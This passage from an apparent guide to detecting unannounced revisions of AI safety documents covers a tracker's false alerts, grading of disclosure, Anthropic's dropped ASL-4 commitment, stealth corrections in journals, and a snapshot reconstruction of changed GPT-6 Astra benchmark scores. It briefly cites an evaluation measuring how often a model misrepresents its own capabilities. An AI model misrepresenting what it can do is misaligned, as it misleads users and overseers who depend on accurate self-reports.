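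ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified* describes a service that fetches each document daily and computes its hash. If the hash is new, software compares the text sentence by sentence, which should screen out parts of a page that change automatically. The service then uses Anthropic's Claude models to help assess the change, an analysis that ConductAtlas acknowledges can contain errors.

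The screening doesn't work well on OpenAI's pages. ConductAtlas' *Version history* (2026) lists eleven changes to the GPT-5.5 page between July 9 and August 20, 2026. Ten were to the links under "Keep reading", where OpenAI promotes its latest posts. In the other, the page title lost the words "GPT-5.5 System Card". Those words were back in the September 2 capture and missing again two days later, so the cause is more likely how ConductAtlas captures the page than an edit by OpenAI. None of the eleven changes affected what OpenAI had written about the model. ConductAtlas rated them all low in severity and described most as editorial.

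Two September records are more misleading. On September 4, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed two links from the GPT-5.5 page, including one to a post called "The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead". It summarized the effect as "removing references to specific prior security incidents". But ConductAtlas's own copy of the new page still links to that post.

The mistake seems to come from a single period. In the old copy, the message "Your browser does not support the video tag." comes just before the link, so the software treated the link as the start of a new sentence. In the new copy, the message is gone and the link runs on from the text before it, so the software counted the old sentence as removed, and the summary repeated the error. The service correctly reported that the second link, to a post on data retention, was no longer on the list.

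Three days later, ConductAtlas (2026) began its summary of a change to the GPT-5 page by stating that OpenAI had removed a reference to the same incident. The link was indeed gone this time, but OpenAI had published two new posts on September 6, and the list has room for only three. ConductAtlas added that the change looked like a rearrangement of links and that the safety language was the same. A reader who saw only the summary's first sentence could still conclude that OpenAI was hiding a security incident.

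A more serious limitation is that these records don't track the cards themselves. The GPT-5.5 page has about ten sentences and a link to the card. If OpenAI rewrote a safety claim in the card without changing this page, the service would not detect it. A summer of trivial alerts is therefore not evidence that the card stayed the same.

The service does monitor the card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) counts 251 modified sentences in a revision detected on July 14, 2026, and attributes most of them to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. The causes are probably the same as in the Opus 4.6 files, because Anthropic had added a changelog here too. The 251 sentences included one real change. On July 10, Anthropic had updated section 8.9.2, on BrowseComp, with instructions for reproducing the test through its public API.

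Readers can't check the count on the site. Instead of a diff, ConductAtlas (2026) gives an explanation that it captured both versions as PDFs and cannot compare their text. It doesn't explain how it arrived at 251 without comparing them. Anyone who has the two PDFs can run the comparison themselves.

The service also rated the Sonnet 5 revision as low in severity, but this rating means little for a safety document. Under its published criteria, severity depends on things like the rights users give up and the obligations they take on, which makes sense for terms of service. If Anthropic had raised a risk estimate in the card from "very low" to "low", no customer's rights would have changed, and the rating might well have been the same.

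ConductAtlas's copies are more useful than its summaries. The service stores each version with its hash and capture time, and links to the Wayback Machine where it can. Readers can use this additional set of dated captures to work out when a developer changed a page. They can also check a PDF of the Sonnet 5 card from an unknown source against the hashes listed for July 8 and July 14.

Those dates can also be misleading. ConductAtlas gives July 14 as the "effective date" of the Sonnet 5 revision, although Anthropic dated it July 10. Either the service missed the new file for a few days, or Anthropic put it online later than the date in the changelog. The record isn't enough to tell which, because it lists only captures that differ from the previous one.

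An alert from a tracker is worth checking against the two copies, though a minute is usually enough to dismiss it. If the words that the summary describes as removed still appear in the new copy, the alert is false. If they are gone, the next step is to check whether they were part of the document or of the page around it. ConductAtlas warns customers in its terms of service not to use its records as the sole basis for legal or compliance decisions, and the same caution makes sense for anyone about to accuse a company of rewriting a safety document.

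## Fifth step: judge whether the change was disclosed and why it was made

Comparing two versions shows what a developer changed, but not why, or whether it told its readers. Disclosure is easier to judge than motive because a notice leaves a record. Notices vary a lot in quality, so it helps to grade them:

| Grade | Where readers can learn of the change | Quiet? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the document, with the old and new text | No | In the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic logged the change from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". |
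| 2 | In the document, without the details | No | In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI noted that it had added information about API safeguards. |
| 3 | Only on another page | Yes, unless the document or its download page leads there | Heron's developer mentions the change in a blog post. |
| 4 | In a notice that the developer added only after someone asked | Yes, until the notice appears | Heron's developer adds a note after a reporter calls. |
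| 5 | Nowhere | Yes | Heron's developer replaces the file and updates the date on its cover. |

Each change needs its own grade, because a notice about one edit can seem to cover them all. *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, by Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues, describes a New York Times article about Elon Musk in which the newspaper softened several paragraphs days after publication. The Times later added a correction, but it was about other changes, such as a misspelled name. The spelling fix would get a high grade and the softened paragraphs the lowest.

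Snapshots can show when a notice appeared. In the Heron example, the April 2 capture has the same weakened promise as the March 20 capture but differs elsewhere. If the difference is a new note about the promise, the developer told readers about the change, but only after the weaker wording had been online for some time.

### Where to look before calling a change quiet

It takes much less work to find a notice than to retract an accusation. A reader can check these places in order:

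1. The whole document, including the last pages. Anthropic puts the changelog near the front of its system cards but at the back of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
2. Every passage on the same subject. The developer may have described the change in different words, so search for several terms.
3. The page that offers the document for download, and any version history or redline it links to.
4. Other copies of the document, and later documents about the same model.
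5. The developer's press office, with the two texts and a specific question.

### The ASL-4 commitment

A dispute from May 2025 shows how much can depend on where someone looks. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises (*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

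The promise was about AI Safety Levels (ASLs), Anthropic's sets of safeguards, which become stricter as models become more dangerous. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released with ASL-3 protections, which it described as a precaution. Lovely wrote that the policy at the time didn't publicly define ASL-4.

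Lovely had looked at the version history on Anthropic's website. In the entry for March 31, 2025, Anthropic reported "minor updates", including a new commitment to reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but didn't mention that it had dropped the old commitment. Lovely later added a note to the top of his published article, saying that a redline PDF linked on the version history page did discuss the change.

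Anthropic also disclosed the change in a changelog at the end of version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). There it said it would no longer promise to "define ASL-N+1 evaluations" before it had ASL-N models, where N is any level. Its stated reason was that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels, so the old approach added needless complexity. Version 2.2, which was in force when Lovely wrote, contains the same passage.

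The passage is easy to miss because it has "ASL-N+1" where the original promise had "ASL-4", so a search for "ASL-4" won't find it. Anthropic also left the changelog out of the contents list in version 2.2, possibly by accident. Two files of version 2.1 have the same date on the cover. One lists the changelog in its contents and has a stray link to a Google Docs file on page 4. In the other, the link is gone, several page numbers in the contents list are different, and the changelog is no longer listed. Anthropic probably removed the link and regenerated the list without noticing that the changelog had dropped out.

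The version history now has a redline for version 2.2 but not for 2.1. Lovely may therefore have opened the 2.2 redline and found this same changelog entry there, as text that Anthropic had not changed since March.

A linked redline shows the exact wording that changed, and anyone who opened the version history could have found it. But a redline marks a moved comma the same way as a dropped promise, so most people rely on the summary beside it. Anthropic's summary included the commitment it had added and left out the one it had removed. A redline is good disclosure when the summary is complete, but with a summary like this one, it mainly helps people who already suspect something.

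Anthropic disclosed the change in a changelog. The disclosure comes close to the top grade because Anthropic stated in the policy what it had dropped, what replaced it and why, though it paraphrased the old promise instead of quoting it. Lovely's narrower complaint about the web page was correct.

Whether Anthropic would have broken the old promise is a separate question. Anthropic told Lovely that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. He replied that the 2023 policy had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and that the current policy didn't include them in the same detail. Both statements are consistent with the documents.

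They also disagreed about what a commitment is. Anthropic wrote in the 2023 policy that it would update the document periodically and make course corrections, which supports reading the policy as a plan. But Anthropic also used the word "commit" there, as Lovely pointed out in the comments below a copy of the Obsolete article. He called the change itself "small potatoes" and said his point was that "commitments that can be changed aren't worth very much". Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company couldn't change the policy at will, because the board had to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it accountable.

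Lovely proposed that Anthropic clearly flag any change important enough to need the Trust's approval. But under the policy, the company consults the Trust on every change, so this rule wouldn't separate important changes from minor ones. A simpler rule would require the company to list every commitment it removes or weakens.

In April 2026, Anthropic promised to log all changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy on the web page and in the policy's changelog. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changelog's entries in its contents. In its July 2026 summary, Anthropic reported that it no longer had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, only with at least 200 employees, so readers can see from the summary alone that the requirement became weaker.

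### Why the developer made the change

A lab can disclose a change it made for a bad reason, or make an innocent change without disclosing it. Listing the possible explanations before looking for evidence helps, because almost any edit can seem to confirm a suspicion.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer found an error. | The old figure conflicts with another figure in the same document. | The developer can't identify the error. |
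| It ran the test again. | The description of the method changed too. | The old and new methods are the same, and the developer reports no new run. |
| It published a draft too early. | The change came within hours, and the old text has gaps or placeholders. | The old text stayed online for weeks. |
| A lawyer or partner asked for it. | The passage is about that partner, who confirms the request. | The partner still publishes the old version. |
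| It wanted to present the same facts more clearly. | The numbers and obligations stayed the same. | The new text allows something that the old text ruled out. |
| It wanted to look better. | The changes favor the developer and followed criticism or a missed promise. | Several of the changes make the developer look worse. |

More than one explanation can be true. A developer may find a real error because it was looking for ways to raise a disappointing score.

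Timing is often the easiest evidence to get. Lovely noticed that TIME published an article about Opus 4 before the launch and then took it down. The restored article had a time stamp of 6:45 a.m. Pacific and went back up at 9:45, so Lovely inferred that somebody had mixed up the time zones. The three-hour gap is the difference between New York and California. Without those times, someone who saw the article disappear might have suspected that Anthropic had objected to the contents.

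Anthropic dropped the ASL-4 promise less than two months before releasing the first model with ASL-3 protections, so it may have realized it would miss its own deadline. It may also have been finishing a restructuring of the levels that it began in October 2024 and had good reason to complete before such a model was ready. Records of the board's approval might show which reason mattered more, but they aren't public.

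A later reversal can also help show why an edit was made. If the developer restores the old text within a day, before anyone has complained, the edit was probably a mistake. If it restores the text after a week of criticism, the edit was more likely deliberate, though it may have been a mistake that the developer didn't notice until people complained.

A developer's reply is most useful when it includes a claim others can check. If the developer says "We gave the model twice as much time," scores should have risen more on long tasks than on short ones. A reply like "We are always improving our documentation" is less useful because it fits every row of the table. A reply can also cite the wrong revision. Anthropic's spokesperson referred Lovely to the October 2024 revision of the policy, but Anthropic's changelog lists the decision to drop the commitment under March 2025. The spokesperson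 also mentioned the past versions on the company's website, where the March entry appears.

### Testing the direction of the changes

When a developer changes several scores, as OpenAI did in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, it is natural to ask whether too many of them went up. The sign test compares the result with coin tosses. Leave out the scores that stayed the same, count the n that changed, and count the k that changed in the developer's favor. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, the probability of at least k favorable changes would be:

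P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose Heron's developer changed eight scores and seven of them improved:

P = [C(8, 7) + C(8, 8)] / 2⁸ = (8 + 1) / 256 ≈ 3.5%

This would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. If seven declines would have been equally striking, the probability doubles to about 7%. With fewer than five changes, the result can't fall below the usual 5% threshold, because even four out of four has a probability of 6.25%.

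A change that lowers a score can still favor the developer. A lower score is better on a test that counts false statements, and on a test where higher is better, lowering a competitor's score makes the developer's own model look better.

The formula also assumes that the changes are independent, which scores changed together usually aren't. Suppose six of Heron's seven improvements came from a single upgrade to the harness. The developer made one decision, and it moved six numbers. Counting that decision once leaves three independent changes, of which two were favorable:

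P = [C(3, 2) + C(3, 3)] / 2³ = (3 + 1) / 8 = 50%

The apparent pattern has disappeared. The four corrections in the Claude Opus 4.6 card also reduce to two changes when grouped by cause. The improved search for leaked answers lowered three scores but counts as one unfavorable change, and the lower score for the older Opus 4.5 counts as one favorable change. One change in each direction is no evidence of bias.

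Even a low probability doesn't prove that the developer was dishonest. If the developer gave the model more time, most scores would rise for a legitimate reason. Developers also tend to investigate surprisingly low scores more readily than surprisingly high ones, so their corrections can be mostly favorable even if each one is accurate. A reader could ask whether the developer also gave competitors' models the extra time and whether it rechecked the high scores.

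### The case for and against editing without notice

Most edits don't matter. Jennifer 8. Lee, who co-founded a site that tracked changes to news articles, calls most of them "absolutely trivial" in The Signal's *Tracking changes to hold newsrooms accountable*. People who look up a score usually want the current one, and a long list of repaired links would make a corrected safety claim harder to find. About half of the 17 news publishers studied by Tsoukaladelis and colleagues put an "updated" tag on all or nearly all of their changed articles, but some showed it on most articles whether or not the researchers had detected a change, which makes the tag no help to readers.

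The person who makes an edit also decides whether it is trivial, but even a one-word edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. In one article in the same study, a publisher changed "western" to "eastern" in a sentence about where Russian officials were sending people from Kherson. Small repairs can also have side effects, and Anthropic's stray link probably had one when the changelog dropped out of the contents list.

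René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher who studies unannounced changes to scientific papers, takes the strictest position. In a statement published by Radboud University, he argues that publishers should disclose every correction, even to a misplaced comma, with the date and the reason.

A developer can satisfy both sides by keeping two records. Software can log every edit automatically, as Git does for model cards on Hugging Face, while a short notice at the top lists only the edits that change the meaning. A reader who doubts that the unlisted edits were trivial can check the log.

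### What journals do

When a journal corrects a paper, it normally adds a notice explaining what it changed and why, according to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification*. Retraction Watch's *Stealth corrections* (2024) recounts an exception that would be grade 4. Aquarius reported a problem with a paper to its publisher, Elsevier, and later found that the paper had changed without a notice. He objected on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published work, and the journal eventually issued a formal correction.

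*The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) documents 131 stealth corrections. A stealth correction is defined there as at least one change to a published article without a correction note or any other sign that it was changed. Unlike the definition of a quiet revision, this one includes changes that don't affect the meaning.

*Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) updated the count with 32 new cases, for a total of 163. Of the new cases, 19 changed the record of how the journal had handled the paper, eight changed the paper's content, four changed details such as ethics or funding statements, and one changed the author information. The total doesn't show how common the practice is, because the researchers relied on their own reports, other volunteers and searches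 of PubPeer for phrases such as "no erratum", and they assume they found only a small minority of cases.

All 19 changes to the handling record were at one publisher, MDPI. In 16 of them, MDPI had moved a paper out of a special issue edited by one of the paper's authors. The Directory of Open Access Journals can delist a journal if such papers make up more than 25% of a special issue, and every move reduced that share. The 16 moves may well have come from one decision, so the sign test would count them once. The 25% rule is better evidence of the motive because it explains why MDPI moved these papers in particular. MDPI denies that removing a paper from a special issue's web page is a stealth correction, and Aquarius and colleagues have found no recent cases at MDPI.

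In the other three cases, MDPI made a peer reviewer anonymous and cited European privacy law, but only after people had linked the reviewer to a "review mill", a network that produces formulaic reviews. The timing looks bad, though that publicity might also lead someone to make a privacy request.

The eight changes to content are closer to a developer replacing a chart in a system card. Three were at Elsevier, which had told the researchers that it did not correct articles without a formal notice. The journals later retracted the papers, but only 4 to 12 months after someone noticed the changes, and readers had no warning in the meantime.

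Scientists still disagree about some of the rules for correcting papers. In Retraction Watch's *A call to end the impact on conclusions test for retraction* (2026), a lawyer for scientific whistleblowers criticizes the idea that authors may correct their data and methods as often as they like if the conclusions stay the same, and hopes that a committee of the US National Academies will address it. System cards raise the same problem. A developer could correct ten safety results and truthfully add that none of the corrections changed its decision to release the model, but readers might reasonably trust the remaining results less.

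### What newspapers do

Print newspapers publish corrections in a later edition, but online they can edit the article itself. Tsoukaladelis and colleagues collected 608,723 articles over nine months and found that publishers had changed 166,712 of them, or 27%. Only 40.5% of the changed articles had any notice of an update, and on average fewer than 5% had an explicit correction or editor's note. The researchers didn't count a new time stamp as a notice, because hardly anyone remembers the old one.

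Publishers differed widely in how often they explained their changes. CNN did so in 25% of the articles it edited, and the Guardian in 0.7%. The Guardian marked all its changed articles as modified, but readers had to click on the time stamp to see this.

Many of the changes fixed grammar or added news to a developing story, so these figures don't mean that 95% of them were improper. The researchers also used a language model, which they had checked by hand, to compare a sample of changed paragraphs with the originals. For most publishers, it classified between 15% and 25% of the changed paragraphs as no longer following from the originals. Some of those paragraphs only added new facts, but publishers probably still changed the meaning of many articles without explaining it.

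In June 2012, three outsiders, Lee and the brothers Eric and Greg Price, built NewsDiffs in 38 hours, according to Poynter (2012). It saved successive versions of articles from the home pages of CNN and the New York Times and displayed the differences. Price and Sullivan (2013), in *NewsDiffs*, pointed out that libraries archive the print version, which most people don't read. When former New York mayor Ed Koch died, the site recorded how the Times expanded his obituary with paragraphs about his failure to address the AIDS crisis, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Tracking the NYT's evolving Koch obit* (2013). Like the automated trackers of AI companies' pages, NewsDiffs picked up noise, and Eric Price hoped to make it separate meaningful changes from punctuation fixes, Columbia Journalism Review reported.

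The journals' rule suits system cards and safety policies better, because these documents record the basis for a decision and people cite them as fixed texts. A launch post is more like a news article. Readers expect it to be current, but they still need an explicit correction when a score was wrong.

### What a good notice contains

A good correction notice lets someone who read the old version work out whether it affects them, without having to find the old file. It should include:

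- the date of the change and the date of the version it replaces
- the section, table or chart
- the old and new text, or the old and new numbers
- a reason specific enough for others to check
- for a score, whether the old number was wrong or is still right for the old test conditions
- any conclusion or commitment that the change affects
- a link to the old version

The notice belongs in the document itself, near the front, with a short marker beside the changed passage for people who go straight to that page. If the same claim appears in a launch post or an addendum, the developer should correct it there too. For Heron's promise about outside experts, a good notice might read:

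> On March 18, 2026, we changed the second paragraph of Section 3, replacing "Outside experts will test Heron before release" with "We aim to involve outside experts". We released Heron on March 12, before the outside testers had started, so we did not keep the original commitment. We based the decision to release it on internal tests only. The March 3 version is still available at heron.example/card-2026-03-03.pdf.

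If the developer left out the two sentences about the release, the notice would still give the old and new wording accurately, but readers wouldn't learn that the developer had broken its promise.

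## The GPT-6 Astra launch post, reconstructed from snapshots

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of an AI developer changing benchmark scores after publication. OpenAI published it on September 3, 2026, and the Wayback Machine captured it at least six times that afternoon. The next evening, Forlini reported in Fortune that several scores differed between captures and that some had since changed back. OpenAI told Fortune that it had "made fixes" to the numbers, so at least some of the differences were edits rather than faults in the snapshots.

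### The afternoon of September 3

OpenAI had planned to publish the post at 2 p.m. Eastern time. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, both announced the model within twenty seconds of 2:00, so reporters had probably agreed to wait until then. OpenAI did put the post online shortly afterwards, but then withdrew it. Forlini's report gives this sequence, in Eastern time:

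| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 2:00 p.m. | OpenAI publishes the post, and later withdraws it. |
| 2:23 | The archive makes its first snapshot, with the original scores. |
| 3:11 | The archive makes its fifth snapshot. Astra's hallucination rate is still the original one. |
| 3:32 | OpenAI's account on X links to the post, but the link returns an error. |
| 3:50 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posts the link and mentions "a little snag". Fortune still gets the error. |
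| About 4:50 | Fortune can open the post. |
| 5:20 | The archive makes its sixth snapshot, with changed scores. |
| September 4, 8:12 p.m. | Fortune publishes its report. Several scores have changed again. |

Under the usual dating rule, OpenAI changed the scores after 3:11 and no later than 5:20. OpenAI also announced the post on X between those times, so the snapshots can't show which came first. Forlini writes that the scores were different when OpenAI republished the post. If so, most people who opened the post that day saw the changed scores first.

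The report doesn't say when OpenAI withdrew the post. The archive still received the original at 3:11, so the withdrawal probably came later, though a server could have kept delivering a cached copy after an earlier withdrawal. Any error responses in the archive's index between 3:11 and 5:20 (19:11 to 21:20 UTC) would help narrow down the time.

Some of Forlini's times conflict. The report places the 3:11 snapshot about ten minutes before the announcement on X, but puts that announcement at 3:32. It dates the changed scores to both 5:20 and 5:17, which could be two snapshots or an error. 凤凰网's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese summary from September 6, contains the same ten-minute discrepancy, so the mistake was probably in Fortune's report from early on. The summary takes its figures from Fortune, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

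The headline of Fortune's report about unannounced edits also doesn't match the words in its web address, which suggests that an editor reworded the headline after publication. The article has no note about a change. The mismatch isn't proof, because publishers sometimes write the address separately.

### The scores in each version

The table lists every score Forlini reported as changed, along with Astra's unchanged mathematics score. The last column is from later English copies of OpenAI's post, *GPT-6 Astra*. All scores are percentages, and a dash means nobody reported the figure for that version.

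| Test and model | Press draft | Sept. 3, 2:23 p.m. | Sept. 3, 5:20 p.m. | Sept. 4, Fortune's report | Later copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Astra (lower is better) | – | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | – | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | – | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 87.8 | 78 | 83 | 87.8 |
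| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83 | 80.5 | 83 | 83.0 |
| ExploitBench (June–August), GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding), Astra | – | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | – | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Astra | 98.6 | – | – | 99.99 | 99.9 |

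GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous leading model, and the Claude models are Anthropic's. Forlini doesn't date the coding and HealthBench changes exactly, but writes that four other measures changed along with the hallucination rate in the 5:20 snapshot. Exactly four other measures in the table changed after publication, so the table places all four changes in that snapshot.

The 4.2% "hallucination rate" probably measures how often Astra makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, not how often it makes factual errors in general. OpenAI lists the benchmark among its alignment results and describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims, which seems to be the same test. In the later copies, OpenAI also states that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. This fits the original scores, which have a ratio of about 2.9 (12.2 / 4.2), but not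 the 5:20 scores, which have a ratio of 4.7.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the scores appear to come from only 41 questions. OpenAI never gives this number in the post, but almost all the published scores fit it:

40 / 41 = 97.6%

36 / 41 = 87.8%

33 / 41 = 80.5%

32 / 41 = 78.0%

If there were 41 questions, Fable 5.1's score fell by four correct answers between the first snapshot and the sixth, and Sol's fell by one. Sol's 83.0% is slightly off, because 34 / 41 is 82.9%, but OpenAI may have rounded it to 83 before adding the decimal.

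Fable 5.1's score of 83% on September 4 may be a copying error by OpenAI or Fortune, because it equals Sol's score in the neighboring column of OpenAI's table. Otherwise, OpenAI changed the score a third time to return it to 87.8%.

Another FrontierMath score still differs between language versions of the post. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5, the older Anthropic model, at 87.8% in English but at 90.2% in Spanish, Japanese and Filipino, a difference of one correct answer out of 41. OpenAI may have updated the pages at different times, but these copies have no revision dates, so we can't tell which score is newer.

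### Which changes favored OpenAI

Eight scores changed between 2:23 and 5:20. Five changes favored OpenAI: the hallucination scores for Astra and Sol improved, as did Sol's ExploitBench score and Astra's coding score, while the mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 got worse. The other three were unfavorable to OpenAI: Sol's mathematics score got worse, and two Anthropic models' HealthBench scores improved. Under a sign test, if each change were equally likely to help or hurt OpenAI, at least five of the eight would help it 36% of the time.

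The count is different if we ask whether each change made Astra, the model OpenAI was launching, look better relative to the others. A better score for Sol, for example, makes Astra's improvement look smaller. By this standard, four changes helped Astra and four hurt it. Changes within one test probably had a common cause, so it is fairer to count tests. Three tests (hallucination, mathematics and coding) moved in Astra's favor and two (ExploitBench and HealthBench) moved against it, which is as even a split as five tests allow.

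The count doesn't support the claim that OpenAI systematically edited the scores in its own favor. But it gives a 0.2-point gain in coding the same weight as much larger changes. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics doubled from 9.8 to 19.6 points, and its hallucination rate fell by half. OpenAI mentioned both mathematics and alignment in the post's introduction, so these changes affected Astra's main selling points.

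The change least favorable to Astra was on ExploitBench, where Sol's score was revised from 5.5% to 11.5%. Astra scores 39.0% in the later copies, about seven times Sol's original score but only 3.4 times the revised one. A company trying only to flatter its new model would have had little reason to make that change.

Most of the eight changes didn't last. Someone who compared only the 2:23 snapshot with a later copy would find three differences in these scores: gains of 0.2 points for Astra and of 1.5 and 1.9 points for Anthropic's models. That reader might conclude that OpenAI had mostly corrected mistakes that were unfair to a competitor, and would not know that the reported hallucination rate had fallen to 2% and gone back up.

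### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI gave Fortune three accounts of the withdrawal. It first blamed a bug in its content management system, then an internet outage. Finally, it said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark scores.

Other coverage partly supports the claim about an outage. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'* (Schoon, 2026), published at 4:50 p.m., mentions an outage earlier that day. Latent Space, a newsletter that collects posts by AI researchers, recorded delays and a broken blog post. An outage could explain the error messages, but not why OpenAI would need to keep its reason for withdrawing the post confidential. The first two answers may have been guesses by a press office that didn't yet know the reason. There is no public evidence that OpenAI withdrew the post because of the scores.

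OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by "a few percentage points" depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had changed the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available models perform.

Random variation could account for much of the FrontierMath change, since a model could plausibly get four fewer questions right on another run. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced the result and then changed it back. Variation is also a poor explanation for the hallucination scores, because Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8, and both later returned to exactly their original values. This looks more like OpenAI switching between two grading methods or two sets of questions.

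The score changes could also have been a mistake. According to Forlini, separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team, which publishes them. When OpenAI republished the post in a hurry, someone could have used a table with a few wrong entries. That would explain why five of the eight scores eventually returned to their original values. The other three didn't, so the 5:20 table can't simply have been an outdated draft. OpenAI could settle this by saying which evaluation run produced each score.

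OpenAI did give a specific reason for one score, Sol's result on ExploitBench (June–August). This internal test measures whether a model can exploit 20 recent security flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On September 4, OpenAI told Fortune that it was considering returning Sol's score to 5.5%, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. It later restored 5.5%, but the footnote in later copies gives a different reason for the gap. According to the footnote, the 5.5% is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using Sol's "max" setting wouldn't face. It also gives 11.5% as Sol's score at "similar settings" when the model hit fewer limits.

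The 5.5% score is fairer if the 11.5% required a reasoning level that customers can't use, but it is too low if an artificial limit lowered Sol's score. Both explanations could be true if the "similar settings" included the unavailable reasoning level, but the footnote doesn't explain what those settings were. It would also help to know how many times OpenAI ran the test. Without partial credit, a single run on 20 flaws can only produce a multiple of 5%, so the scores must be averages over several runs or include partial credit.

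### What the critics and Chen made of it

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They told Fortune that this "can be done in a very tight timeframe" and helps with marketing. OpenAI does disclose in the post that its scores are the maximum at any effort level. That could explain the small gain on coding, but not why OpenAI later gave up the better hallucination score.

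Their criticism of the system card is stronger. They said it contained "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. The PDF's table of contents supports them. The hallucination section starts on page 19 and the next section starts on page 20. Its only subsection covers cases that users had flagged, which sounds like a different test.

Whether the change from 4.2% to 2% could be chance depends on the number of items in the test. With 500 items, misleading answers would have fallen from 21 to 10, which is unlikely but possible between two runs of the same model. With 5,000 items, they would have fallen from 210 to 100, which is very unlikely to be chance.

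Chen, the benchmark researcher at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Fortune that the updates didn't surprise him because scores often shift in the final hours before a launch, usually due to "final launch logistics". He still thinks companies should explain such changes. His explanation fits the change between the press draft and the published post well, but fits the later changes less well, because OpenAI had already published the original scores and went back to many of them.

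Forlini also reports that companies usually take competitors' scores from public leaderboards rather than testing the models themselves. But for HealthBench Professional, OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran all the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5 instead. This could have raised Fable 5.1's score, but not Opus 5's, which rose even more. The two changes that most clearly helped Anthropic therefore came from OpenAI's own testing, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was looking only for results that made it look good.

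### How the harness moved the ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn to solve unfamiliar environments. The draft OpenAI gave reporters before the launch listed Astra's score as 98.6%. Forlini's report in Fortune gives the published score as 99.99%, but the copies of the post give 99.9%, so the extra digit may be an error in the report. OpenAI told Fortune that it always verifies its evaluations before publication and that such adjustments are normal.

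The harness made a much bigger difference. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses. In ARC Prize's standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide which notes to carry forward. OpenAI's harness preserves Astra's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

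| Harness | Reasoning level | Astra's score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| OpenAI's harness | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| OpenAI's harness | None | 96.7% | – |

In OpenAI's harness with no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best score in the standard harness. On games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning level, the runs in OpenAI's harness used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

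Both scores are worth reporting. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it tests them under the same conditions. OpenAI writes that its own harness better matches real-world performance and that its settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Constantin acknowledges that The Next Web's own launch coverage repeated this comparison.

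On launch day, OpenAI seems to have published a figure that would have helped. In kibae's Hacker News discussion, *GPT-6 Astra*, a reader called intenex quoted a note estimating that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the same harness as Astra. That allows two fair comparisons:

- In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.
- In OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 99.9%, and OpenAI estimated about 30% for Sol.

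Astra's score is about eight times Sol's in the standard harness and about three times Sol's in OpenAI's harness. Comparing Astra's score from one harness with Sol's from the other raises the ratio to almost thirteen.

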